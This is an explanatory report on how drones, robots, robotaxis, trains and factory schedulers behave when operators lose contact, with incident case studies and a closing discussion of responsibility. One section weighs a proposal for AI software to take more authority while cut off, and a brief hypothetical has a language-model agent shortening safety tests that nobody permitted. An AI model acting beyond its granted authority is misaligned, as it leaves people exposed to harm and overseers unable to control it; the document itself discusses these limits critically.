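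Some drones automatically signal a lost link by switching their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar, to code 7400. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) explains that the existing codes for radio failure and general emergency don't fit, because a drone that has lost its link is still flying stably under its own systems, and a separate code leaves the emergency code free in case its engine fails later. The United Kingdom has also adopted 7400, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. CAAF's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority, dates the corresponding international amendment to June 2026.

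Controllers need time as well as a signal. Research for the FAA suggests that they should be told of a lost link within two minutes, and that the drone shouldn't turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. A drone that immediately turned for home would probably surprise everyone around it. Unmanned Airspace reports that RTCA, an American standards group, also started its work on lost-link procedures from the principle that the aircraft should look predictable to other pilots and controllers.

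A drone that loses its link is not fully predictable, because its collision-avoidance system stays active. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, notes that the drone may therefore manoeuvre away from any aircraft that comes close, including a military one sent to intercept it. A panel of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has drafted amendments that would warn intercepting pilots about this. The safety system overrides the programmed route, much as the light beam in front of a press overrides a production plan.

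The rules are still changing. ICAO set its procedures for control links to apply from 26 November 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations* gives the same date for ICAO's wider standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft internationally, but Diotalevi reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended postponing those standards to November 2030.

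In the United States, the Part 108 rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposed version would require operators to ensure communications coverage, particularly for lost links (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*), and to report unplanned landings and losses of control (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*). Those reports could supply some of the figures on fallback use that Zhong and colleagues ask for.

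The proposal also favours highly automated drones with simple controls. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups object to what they see as a ban on manual control by pilots. Such a ban would make losing the link less disruptive, since the drone would already be flying itself, but even with a working link, pilots couldn't take manual control when the software met a problem it couldn't handle.

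Autonomous mining trucks normally stop when they lose contact. The main international standard for them is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. The contents list of the earlier edition, ISO (2017), includes an all-stop system and a remote stop system. A stop command sent by radio can't reach a truck that has lost its link, so the truck also has to stop by itself. Stopping suits a mine because the operator controls the roads and can train everyone who drives on them. According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), the standard's requirements also ensure that a machine can remain in a safe state even if one of its positioning mechanisms fails, which is one way it could receive false data.

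A large, loaded crewless ship may need kilometres to stop, compared with the truck's 53 metres, and wind and current will move it afterwards. In open water, the fallback state that IMO's code allows for might mean continuing the voyage while avoiding other ships. Near a coast, it might mean anchoring or holding position with thrusters. The code requires the master to approve changes to the voyage plan. A remote master can't do this while contact is lost, so he or she would need to approve the fallback routes before the ship sails.

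Spacecraft use the longest time-outs because a deep-space probe is often out of contact for hours in normal operation. Its command-loss timer typically runs for days, and each valid command from Earth restarts it. If the timer runs out, the software responds as if the probe's radio is probably at fault. It may switch to a backup receiver, turn an antenna towards Earth and try other combinations of equipment until a command gets through.

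A one-week timer is about 300,000 times as long as the truck's two seconds. The truck becomes dangerous within seconds of losing supervision, while a probe can coast safely for weeks but could be lost forever if its receiver stays broken. The timer can also run out because controllers forget to send a command, as happened to Voyager 2 in 1978 after a week without one.

### Priorities that outlast their reasons

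A fallback behaviour covers the first seconds or minutes. If the break lasts longer, a scheduler inside the plant may keep working through its queue, and it needs a rule for which orders still apply. An urgent priority reflects what the manager knew before the link failed. The customer may since have found parts elsewhere, but the scheduler will keep putting that customer first.

An expiry time limits the damage. Suppose an urgent order in the bracket plant has five batches, and each takes the robot cell two hours. Job A, which takes four hours, was due to start at 20:00.

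1. At 20:00 the production manager puts the urgent order first for six hours and goes home. The cell starts batch 1.
2. At 20:01 the plant's connection to the outside fails. The scheduler and the machines inside the plant keep working.
3. At 21:00 the customer calls the manager to say that one batch will be enough. The manager enters a cancellation, which waits on the manager's laptop.
4. At 22:00 and midnight the cell starts batches 2 and 3, because the priority is still in force.
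5. At 02:00 the priority expires. The scheduler recalculates with the ordinary weights and starts job A.
6. At 06:00 the cell finishes job A and the connection returns, ten hours after it failed.

The cell spent four hours on batches that the customer no longer needed that night. Without the expiry, it would have spent another four on batches 4 and 5, and job A would have been waiting when the manager reconnected. But if the customer had still needed all five batches, the expiry would have delayed the last two by putting job A ahead of them.

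How long a priority lasts after contact is lost should therefore depend on how quickly the reason for it could change. A shortage of parts at a customer's plant may end within hours. A priority for repairing a faulty guard should last until someone repairs the guard. A government-rated order keeps its legal force when the plant loses its internet connection, so a scheduler shouldn't let it lapse after six hours without contact.

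In the earlier example, the manager's rule for putting job A first worked best when it expired at the start of the job. A priority that has to survive a break in contact also needs a time limit, because the event that ends it may never happen, or nobody may be able to report it. The scheduler should measure that limit from when the manager gave the priority. Counting from 20:01, when the link failed, would make little difference here, but it would give a priority set five hours before a break almost five extra hours.

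The scheduler should also check the expiry only when it is about to start a job, because the cell can't interrupt a job. If a tool change had delayed batch 3 until 00:30, the cell should still have finished it at 02:30.

### What the software may rearrange in silence

An expiry limits how long old orders last, but not what the scheduler does on its own authority. A plant can limit this before contact is lost. It might let the scheduler reorder jobs that a planner has already released, but not accept new ones or send materials to another site. It could also cap the total delay to any job. With a cap of four hours, job A would have started at midnight, two hours before the priority expired.

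These limits conflict with the reason for having a scheduler on site. The longer a break lasts, the less the plan matches conditions outside, which is a reason for the scheduler to do less. But more machines will also have failed and more materials will have run out, so the old plan becomes harder to follow. A reasonable compromise is to let the scheduler respond to faults it can still observe inside the plant, but not act on guesses about customers.

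Fleet managers already limit how far a robot can travel after losing contact, since it goes no further than the last point released to it. VDA's specification calls the released stretch of the route the "base". At 1.5 metres a second, a robot can continue for 27 seconds after the link fails if its base is 40 metres long, and for more than three minutes if it is 300 metres long. The length of the base therefore works like a time-out, with the same trade-off, since a short base makes robots halt at every brief dropout.

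The fleet manager can't take back the base, the stretch of route it has released to the robot. VDA reasons that wireless messages may arrive late or never, so the fleet manager must treat that stretch as already driven. The fleet manager can send a cancellation, but VDA considers that unreliable for the same reason.

Someone on site can often do better than any of these rules. In the timeline, the manager's laptop lost its connection to the plant, but the phones may well have worked. The manager could have called the night supervisor at 21:05 and asked for the cancellation, saving the four wasted hours. This requires the plant to have given the supervisor authority over the plan while the connection is down, and the supervisor needs a way to confirm who is calling. If nobody has that authority, the supervisor can stop the cell for safety, but not because it is making the wrong batches.

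### Reconnection

Commands that wait out a loss of contact can be out of date when they arrive. Suppose the manager also typed "run job A first" at 23:00. When contact returns at 06:00, the laptop sends both waiting commands. The cancellation does nothing because the priority has already expired. But the cell has just finished job A, so if the scheduler simply carries out the second command, the cell might make the whole job again.

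To prevent this, each command can include a time limit and the conditions it depends on, such as "if job A has not started". The plant should also report its current state before it accepts any command. The manager would then see the waiting commands as proposals, next to a record of the night's work, and could delete both commands.

Numbering commands lets a machine reject any that arrive late or out of order. Under VDA's specification, each order has an identifier, and each update to it has a higher number than the last. A robot working from update 5 rejects update 4 if it arrives late. The robot also checks that an update begins at the last point of its released route, to detect whether an earlier update was lost. Once the fleet manager has cancelled an order, the robot refuses further updates to it and reports a warning.

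However, a robot can't tell from the update number whether a whole order is out of date. An order stuck in the network for an hour has its own identifier and starts at update 0, just like a new one, so an idle robot near the order's starting point could accept it. A time limit on each order would prevent this.

Numbering also has to protect against an attacker who records a genuine "start" command and transmits it again later. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists protection against such replays among ICAO's security requirements for drone control links, along with checks on who sent a command and whether anyone altered it.

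Having two commanders at once is harder to deal with than receiving an old message. Suppose a plant has a backup scheduler that takes over when the main one stops responding. If only the connection between the two has failed, the main scheduler is still running, and the robots may receive orders from both. This can also happen with people, when a supervisor takes local command during an outage and the manager later resumes work from home without noticing that the supervisor has taken over.

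One remedy is to number each period of command. If the main scheduler holds period 7 and the backup takes over with period 8, a robot that has received a command from period 8 rejects everything from period 7. But a robot that can reach only the main scheduler never receives the new number, so it keeps following period 7 orders and may drive into an aisle that the backup has assigned to another robot.

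The main scheduler therefore also needs a lease, a right to command that expires unless it is renewed. Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds and both schedulers renew it through a third computer. If the main scheduler can't renew, it stops sending orders after 30 seconds. The backup waits 40 seconds before it starts, which leaves a margin in case their clocks differ. For at least 10 seconds, neither scheduler is in command. Robots may still be driving their released routes, so the backup has to treat those routes as occupied until the robots report where they are.

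The manager's screen at 06:00 should show that the supervisor has command, and command should return to the manager only when both confirm the handover. If the supervisor has gone home without releasing command, the manager will need a way to reclaim it after checking that nobody is working inside the cell.

### Should software take over during the break?

Most of these rules make the machines do less while nobody can reach them. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* for research into software that can do more, acting as a temporary operator until people return. They describe a port where the AI loses its connection to its remote supervisors as several container ships approach. If the AI pauses docking, the ships queue and waste fuel. If it rigidly follows the old schedule, it doesn't account for worsening weather or a ship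 with an emergency. Software with more authority could change the docking order and reroute ships.

Jacobsen and colleagues want to avoid an abrupt switch between human and software control. The software should signal that it is taking on more control, and mark decisions made with incomplete information, such as a rerouting without a weather report. When people reconnect, they should be able to review its decisions in a log and adjust or reverse them. In the bracket plant, a useful log entry would record that the cell ran batches 2 and 3 under a priority that nobody had confirmed since 20:00.

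The strongest argument for letting an AI take over when contact is lost is that doing nothing is also a decision. Ships keep arriving at the port, and keeping the last plan can turn out worse than switching to a mediocre new one. However, this is a position paper about an imagined port, and it includes no test of an AI that took over during a break in contact.

How reliable the software must be depends on how much lateness a mistake would cause. Suppose that keeping the old plan while contact is lost would cause 10 hours of lateness, a good rearrangement would cause 4, and a bad one would cause 30. Letting the software rearrange the work would then reduce expected lateness only if the chance of a bad rearrangement is below 6 in 26, or about 23%. The software's record on ordinary days is weak evidence of that chance, because during a break in contact it works with older information, and the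 fault that cut off the operators may have cut off some of its sensors too.

Jacobsen and colleagues say that AI systems tend to retain old information without detecting that it is obsolete, so a port's software might keep favouring a crane for its past reliability although recent maintenance records show wear. A long loss of contact would make this worse. The operators would also return to a situation they did not create, and they might need some time to read the log before they could safely change anything.

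Giving the software more authority when the link is lost is also a security risk, because anyone who can jam a radio can trigger the change. An attacker who has already tampered with the software's data would then only need to keep humans from intervening. The extra authority should therefore never include releasing stops, raising speed limits or overriding the safety layer.

It seems reasonable to let the software make decisions that people can easily reverse. A port could let it reorder ships that are still hours away, but not move one that has already docked. The bracket plant could test its arrangement by disconnecting the link during a quiet shift, while a supervisor stays on the floor and the manager writes down the orders he or she would have given. The plant could then compare those orders with the software's decisions to estimate for itself how often the software goes wrong when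 nobody can correct it.

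## What has happened when operators lost contact with their machines?

A plant that deliberately disconnects its own link can do it during a quiet shift, with somebody near the switch. Real failures come during snowstorms, blackouts and night shifts, often together with another fault. The best-documented cases involve a power grid, the streets of two cities, a railway and a mine. They are well documented because public bodies investigated them or questioned the companies. These cases are much better evidence of what happens when a failure lasts than of how often links fail. They are poor evidence of frequency because nobody writes a report on a link that recovers within a minute.

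### Polish wind and solar farms that kept generating

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a Polish national team that handles cyberattacks. Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, where a controller sends readings to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The attackers disabled these controllers, so the grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely.

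The turbines and solar panels kept generating, and the national grid stayed stable. The attackers' access might have let them stop generation too. CERT Polska reports that the grid would have coped that day even with the loss of all 30 farms, so continuing to generate was a low-risk fallback. It would be riskier on a sunny, windy afternoon when the grid has too much power and an operator may need to tell farms to produce less.

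Few people could do anything at the farms straight away, because such substations normally have no staff. The substations typically have a main communication link and a backup, but both depend on the same controller, so the backup was no help once the controller failed. A controller that cannot start can't be repaired over the network, so control could return only after somebody had repaired or replaced the equipment in person.

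A machine that runs without supervision also depends on its local protection. In two cases the attackers disabled protection relays. At some sites they also damaged the computer that shows the substation's state, which a visiting technician would have wanted to check first. Generation continued, but with fewer of the safeguards that make it reasonable to leave a substation unattended.

At a smaller power station attacked on the same morning, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the machines did stop. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026), the attackers switched its controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down at about 7:00, and operators on site began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups.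 Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

The operators did this without knowing they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The attackers were still in the network while the staff restored the machines, and remained there until about ten past ten. The reset also erased the controllers' records, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months. A plant manager would probably make the same choice in the middle of winter, but copies of the records on another computer would have limited what was lost.

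CERT Polska now recommends that companies keep such copies. It also advises them to trust the private mobile networks that connect these sites no more than they trust the internet, separate the devices on those networks from one another, and replace factory-set passwords. These recommendations are not evidence that the sites have changed. The team also asks companies to report unexplained breakdowns as well as confirmed attacks, since it recognised this attack only because it knew about the others.

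### Why robotaxis are useful evidence, and where they are not

People supervise robotaxi fleets and fleets of factory robots similarly. Each vehicle makes its own driving decisions, a few remote staff help many vehicles, and a vehicle that can't resolve a situation usually stops and sends them a request for help. Robotaxi fleets are also large, and police, passengers and city officials can see them fail, whereas a factory that loses contact with 40 robots for an hour may not tell anyone.

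The comparison is weaker for the harm a stopped machine does. A robotaxi company can't keep strangers and ambulances away from a stopped car, whereas a plant can close an aisle. A stopped machine in a factory also holds up the machines around it. Robotaxis are therefore better evidence of how remote staff cope with a sudden load than of how dangerous a stop would be in a warehouse.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

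On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove in the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for an answer.

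In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than normal, and answers took longer, so some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. By this account, the connection still worked but the people answering couldn't keep up, which for a car in the middle of an intersection had much the same effect as a lost link.

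The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that afternoon and evening. California counts such a stop when a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which is nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

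Waymo's remote staff could advise a car but not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the steps firefighters take when a robotaxi is in their way. They first try hand signals and, if those fail, talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it.

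This takes too long if the company is slow to answer. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street that a fire crew needed. A dispatcher was still waiting for someone to answer 21 minutes after the city had told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road.

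SFMTA is careful about how much of the disruption it blames on the cars. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, but the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. City records contain 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and probably understate the problem because staff were too busy to record every blocked street.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A fleet can stop accepting work immediately, but each machine stays where it is until it has a destination and a clear route. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

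In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software created the staff's workload by sending confirmation requests and waiting for answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They suited a small fleet, but a larger one crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so even occasional requests added up and contributed to blocked roads.

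### How remote staff fall behind

Suppose 20 people supervise a fleet and each clears two requests a minute, for a total of 40. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A request sent at that point will wait 15 minutes for an answer, because the staff can clear only 40 a minute. These figures are illustrative and not Waymo's.

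In general, if $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and the staff clear $\mu$, where $\lambda$ is larger, the wait for a new request after $t$ minutes is

$$W(t) = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

During the surge, the wait for an answer grows by half a minute every minute, so after four minutes it passes two minutes, California's threshold for a reportable stop. The same staff would have answered almost at once at 35 requests a minute, so short answer times before the surge would have given a supervisor little warning.

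Extra staff help less if they arrive late. Ten more people after 30 minutes would raise the handling rate to 60 requests a minute, which would stop the queue from growing but leave a ten-minute wait. If the surge ends and requests fall to 30 a minute, the original 20 people would need another hour to clear the backlog. Preventing a third of the requests from the start would have kept the queue from forming.

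Waymo now alerts managers to a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, so they can react before the wait becomes long. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Similarly, when a conveyor fails, a plant could notify every robot of the fault at once instead of leaving each one to detect it and request help.

The formula overestimates the queue in long surges because a waiting machine doesn't send new requests. In a fleet of 829 cars, 600 waiting requests would mean that almost three quarters of the cars were standing still, and the remaining cars could hardly produce 60 requests a minute. The queue would level off because most of the fleet had stopped.

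The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, a car that blocks an ambulance waits 15 minutes behind cars at empty intersections. If that request goes to the front, somebody can answer it within seconds. The urgent order in the bracket plant raised the same problem, but here the person who knows what is urgent is a paramedic in the street, who may have no way to report it except a hotline that nobody answers.

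Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free one car before responding to the next can help. A company that treats each car as a separate case will find that difficult. A factory's fleet manager has an advantage because it already clears deadlocks between robots.

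Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking should address. San Francisco disagrees and wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, make companies test those plans with local agencies, and give cities data on where and for how long cars stop. The city has a good argument that the problem was foreseeable, because its dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025. City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they were not convinced its promises were sufficient.

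### Baidu in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, The Express Tribune (2026) reports.

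The cause of the stoppage is less certain than many accounts suggest. The police suspected a system failure and continued to investigate. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that the cars probably lost communication with Baidu's central system, since a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many at once. A later commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), presents this explanation as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a built-in rule to stop.

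A lost connection would also fit the recorded message that passengers heard in one car, which mentioned a "network issue". But according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), neither Baidu nor the government had published the details by late July, and FintecDaily (2026) reported in September that Baidu still had not. A communication failure is the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether the network, the central computers or something else failed first.

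The cars' behaviour is better established. They stopped in traffic lanes, some of them on elevated ring roads, and videos showed other vehicles running into them from behind. Brettin and colleagues simulated this kind of collision. The police said nobody was injured.

Passengers had very different experiences when they asked for help. One pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, heard there was a network fault and got out. Another told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off SOS calls and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to ifeng (2026). A third, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated road and spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

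Lu also told Wang that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If that is right, the car could still drive and had been waiting for someone to respond. An unlocked door is of limited use to passengers if it opens onto a fast road. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff had to go to the cars because nobody at the scene could move them.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. Residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by August people could book rides in a few outlying districts. In one of those districts, users waited a long time without being matched with a car. Reopening in stages limits how many cars a second failure could strand, but the cause of the fault hasn't been published, so outsiders can't judge whether Baidu has fixed it.

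The regulators' response affected the whole industry. Unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) said that the authorities stopped issuing new permits in April, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities. Three agencies also told local governments to review the safety of their fleets. The review ended in late June, and some cities resumed issuing permits in July. Other companies' existing services continued throughout.

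China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, as People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. IGARR's *China* (2026) described a version of the standard on 26 March, five days before the Wuhan outage, so the standard did not begin as a response to it. The final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. 数智研究社 reports that the draft sent for approval in June required cars to handle situations with their own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that stops in a fast lane and waits for an agent would have difficulty meeting such a rule.

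Fortune (2026) calls the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel to Wuhan, but the two need different engineering remedies. In San Francisco the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer, so fewer requests would have helped. If the Wuhan cars really did lose their central system, more staff would not have helped, and only a better fallback in the car would have kept the lanes clear.

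### The ore train that rolled away

At about 3:38 a.m. on 5 November 2018, a loaded BHP ore train in Western Australia lost communication with most of its brakes. The train had a driver, and the broken link was inside the train rather than between it and a remote operator. But a control centre in Perth, roughly 1,000 km away, directed the response, and the danger came from a fallback with a time limit. The sequence below comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

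The train was almost 3 km long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. A cable along its 268 ore cars carried power and commands to electronically controlled air brakes. When one of the cable's connectors came apart, the system applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped at about 3:40 on a downhill slope.

1. At 3:53 the driver left the cab to set the handbrakes, starting from the front. The controller had asked for 101% of them, in effect every car. The driver had not moved the main brake handle to its emergency position. That would have let the air out of the brake pipe and held the brakes on without electricity.
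2. At 4:22 a maintenance crew reported that it had arrived to help. It then set handbrakes on an empty train on the next track by mistake.
3. At 4:38 the brake devices on the disconnected cars had been running on their batteries for 60 minutes. They shut down and released the brakes, as their designers had intended, and the train began to roll with nobody on board.
4. At 4:46 the driver reported the runaway by radio. The driver had slipped when the train moved and knocked the radio off its channel. The driver of the empty train had told the controllers two minutes earlier that the ore train was moving.
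5. At 5:20 the controllers set two crossovers, where trains switch between parallel tracks, so that the train would derail if it took one at speed.
6. At 5:26 it reached the first crossover at 144 km/h and derailed, after travelling about 91 km.

The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody. The controllers had told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place. From Perth, the controllers could not brake the runaway train, but they could still switch the track ahead of it. This crude override worked because it didn't depend on anything on board the train.

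The train's automatic protection system detected the movement and sent several braking requests to the electronic brake system, which could no longer apply the brakes on most of the cars. The protection system could not release the air from the brake pipe itself, so two layers of protection depended on the same broken connection. BHP had added the electronic brakes to the older air brakes between 2011 and 2015, and had largely assessed each system separately.

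One person could not have set the handbrakes in time. In 45 minutes, the driver had worked along between 104 and 114 cars. At that pace, all 268 would have taken almost two hours, but the brakes holding the train held for only one hour. The plan depended on the maintenance crew, and nobody checked that the crew was at the right train until 5:02, when the driver of the empty train called in.

The earlier argument for expiry times doesn't apply to brakes like these, because the train started rolling downhill again when they stopped holding. In the bracket plant, the scheduler returns to its ordinary plan when an urgent priority expires. A designer can let a command lapse only if the machine is safe without it or something else takes over first.

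Moving the brake handle was meant to provide that protection, but the procedure relied on the driver's memory, and BHP had not clearly explained why the step mattered. The investigators thought the driver was probably tired enough after several night shifts to perform worse, but did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway. Drivers now have to complete a form and confirm each action with train control before they leave the cab. BHP also rewrote the instruction to give the reason for the step, reassessed the risk of runaways and introduced a process for examining how its systems work together.

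### Haul trucks that moved during recovery

The near miss with two autonomous haul trucks that WorkSafe WA reported in 2021 involved the same confusion between a machine that has stopped and one that cannot move. Operators were in danger because they could reach the trucks and tried to board them.

A switch that a person can reach from the ground would address this. It should put the truck under local control before anybody touches the ladder, so that a command arriving when the link recovers has no effect.

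The BHP crew that went to help the train driver made a related mistake. The ATSB found that they did not confirm whether the driver had completed the three-step process that protects people working on a train. BHP now requires a supervisor to handle communication between the driver and a crew that goes to help. A mine could appoint somebody to do the same for a stopped truck, though a switch on the truck is harder to forget.

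### How long the fallback lasted and who could get there

| Case | What the machines were set to do | How long that was acceptable | Who could act on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Keep generating | Until a fault, or until the grid needed a change | Normally nobody |
| Waymo cars | Wait for an answer | A minute or two in a traffic lane | First responders, if the company released the car |
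| Baidu cars | Stop, probably because of a lost connection | A minute or two in a traffic lane | Passengers could get out, but police and company staff had to come to the cars |
| BHP train | Hold the brakes on battery power | 60 minutes | The driver and a crew, who went to the wrong train |
| Haul trucks | Stop | Until people approached | The operators who tried to board |

Stopping is not necessarily a bad fallback, even though it led to trouble in four of the five cases, because nobody would have wanted the ore train or the haul trucks to keep going. The farms did better mainly because their fallback needed no human help for a long time, whereas the other machines needed help sooner than anyone could safely give it. The ambulance lost 40 minutes behind a car that should have blocked the lane for no more than a minute or two. The train needed almost two hours of one person's work, but its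 brakes held for only one hour.

People near the machines could not always help. Firefighters in San Francisco stood next to cars that only the company could release, and Lu sat in a working car with no way to move it. At the smaller Polish power station, however, the operators had access to the controllers, backups of the programs and the authority to use them, and they started work within about half an hour.

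A plant can measure these times before anything fails. If a robot in the bracket plant is allowed to block a fire door for at most two minutes, and the night supervisor needs six minutes to reach the robot and switch it to manual control, the plant can't rely on the supervisor to clear the door in time.

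## Who answers for the harm when a delegated decision goes wrong?

When help comes too late, the easiest person to blame is whoever arrived late. Suppose the bracket plant also makes brackets that hold the brakes on passenger lifts. Normally, a test station loads each one beyond its working limit before it leaves the plant. But one of the scheduler's settings lets the scheduler test only four brackets from a batch when time is short. An engineer turned this setting on years ago for ordinary brackets, and nobody excluded the lift brackets when the plant began making them.

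1. At 21:50 the production manager marks a carmaker's order urgent and goes home, leaving the night's plan to the scheduler.
2. At 21:51 the scheduler gives that order most of the test station's night. A batch of 40 lift brackets keeps only enough time for a sample. Another 60, which the lift maker needs in the morning, move to the next day.
3. At 22:20 the four sampled brackets pass, and robots load all 40. The truck leaves at 22:40.
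4. At 22:50 the remote operator opens the change, one of 70 in the night's list. The screen shows an order number and the word "sample", but not what the brackets are for.
5. Three weeks later a cracked bracket breaks, a lift stops with a jolt, and a passenger breaks a wrist.

If one bracket in the 40 was cracked, a full test would have found it. A random sample of four had a 10% chance.

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
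|---|---|---|
| Production manager | The carmaker's order was urgent | Checked which work it would displace before going home |
| Remote operator | Nothing until 22:50, then an order number and "sample" | Stopped the robots before 22:40, or asked afterwards what the brackets were for |
| Site owner | The plant had started making lift parts and ran at night on delegated control | Excluded lift parts from the setting, and put safety-related changes at the top of the list |
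| Software maker | Customers would use the setting under time pressure | Required a confirmation for each product before the setting applied |

The operator had 49 minutes to prevent the accident and no sign that this change mattered more than the other 69, whereas the owner and the software maker had months.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Philosophers disagree about whether anybody is responsible in cases like this. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the maker does if it doesn't.

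When a machine keeps learning, it is harder to hold its maker or operator responsible for what it does. The maker can't predict how it will behave after months on site, and the operator may know too little or react too slowly to supervise it. Matthias argues that machines that learn by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, and that society won't give them up. Nobody can then justly be held responsible for some of the harm, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

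The remote operator resembles one of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and if the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias holds nobody responsible. But the delay to Mars is unavoidable, and somebody at the plant chose to put 70 changes in one list. The scheduler also hadn't learned anything. It used a permission an engineer had given it, and anyone who compared that setting with the product list could have predicted the result.

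A responsibility gap is more plausible if the plant uses an agent built on a language model and the agent devises the sample test itself, because nobody permitted that step. But somebody still gave the agent access to the test plan without a rule to protect lift parts.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. They argue that people who hand a decision to a machine answer for the risk they took, so they need to foresee only the kind of error, not the exact one. An owner who lets software shorten tests can foresee that it will one day shorten the wrong test. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of a learning lift controller might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

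This denial is convincing for the bracket plant, but less so if everyone took reasonable care, tested the limits and was still surprised. Somebody could then fairly owe the passenger money and an explanation, but it would be hard to say who deserved blame. Matthias makes the gap look wider than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together.

### The nearest person takes the blame

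*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and people still consider the technology sound.

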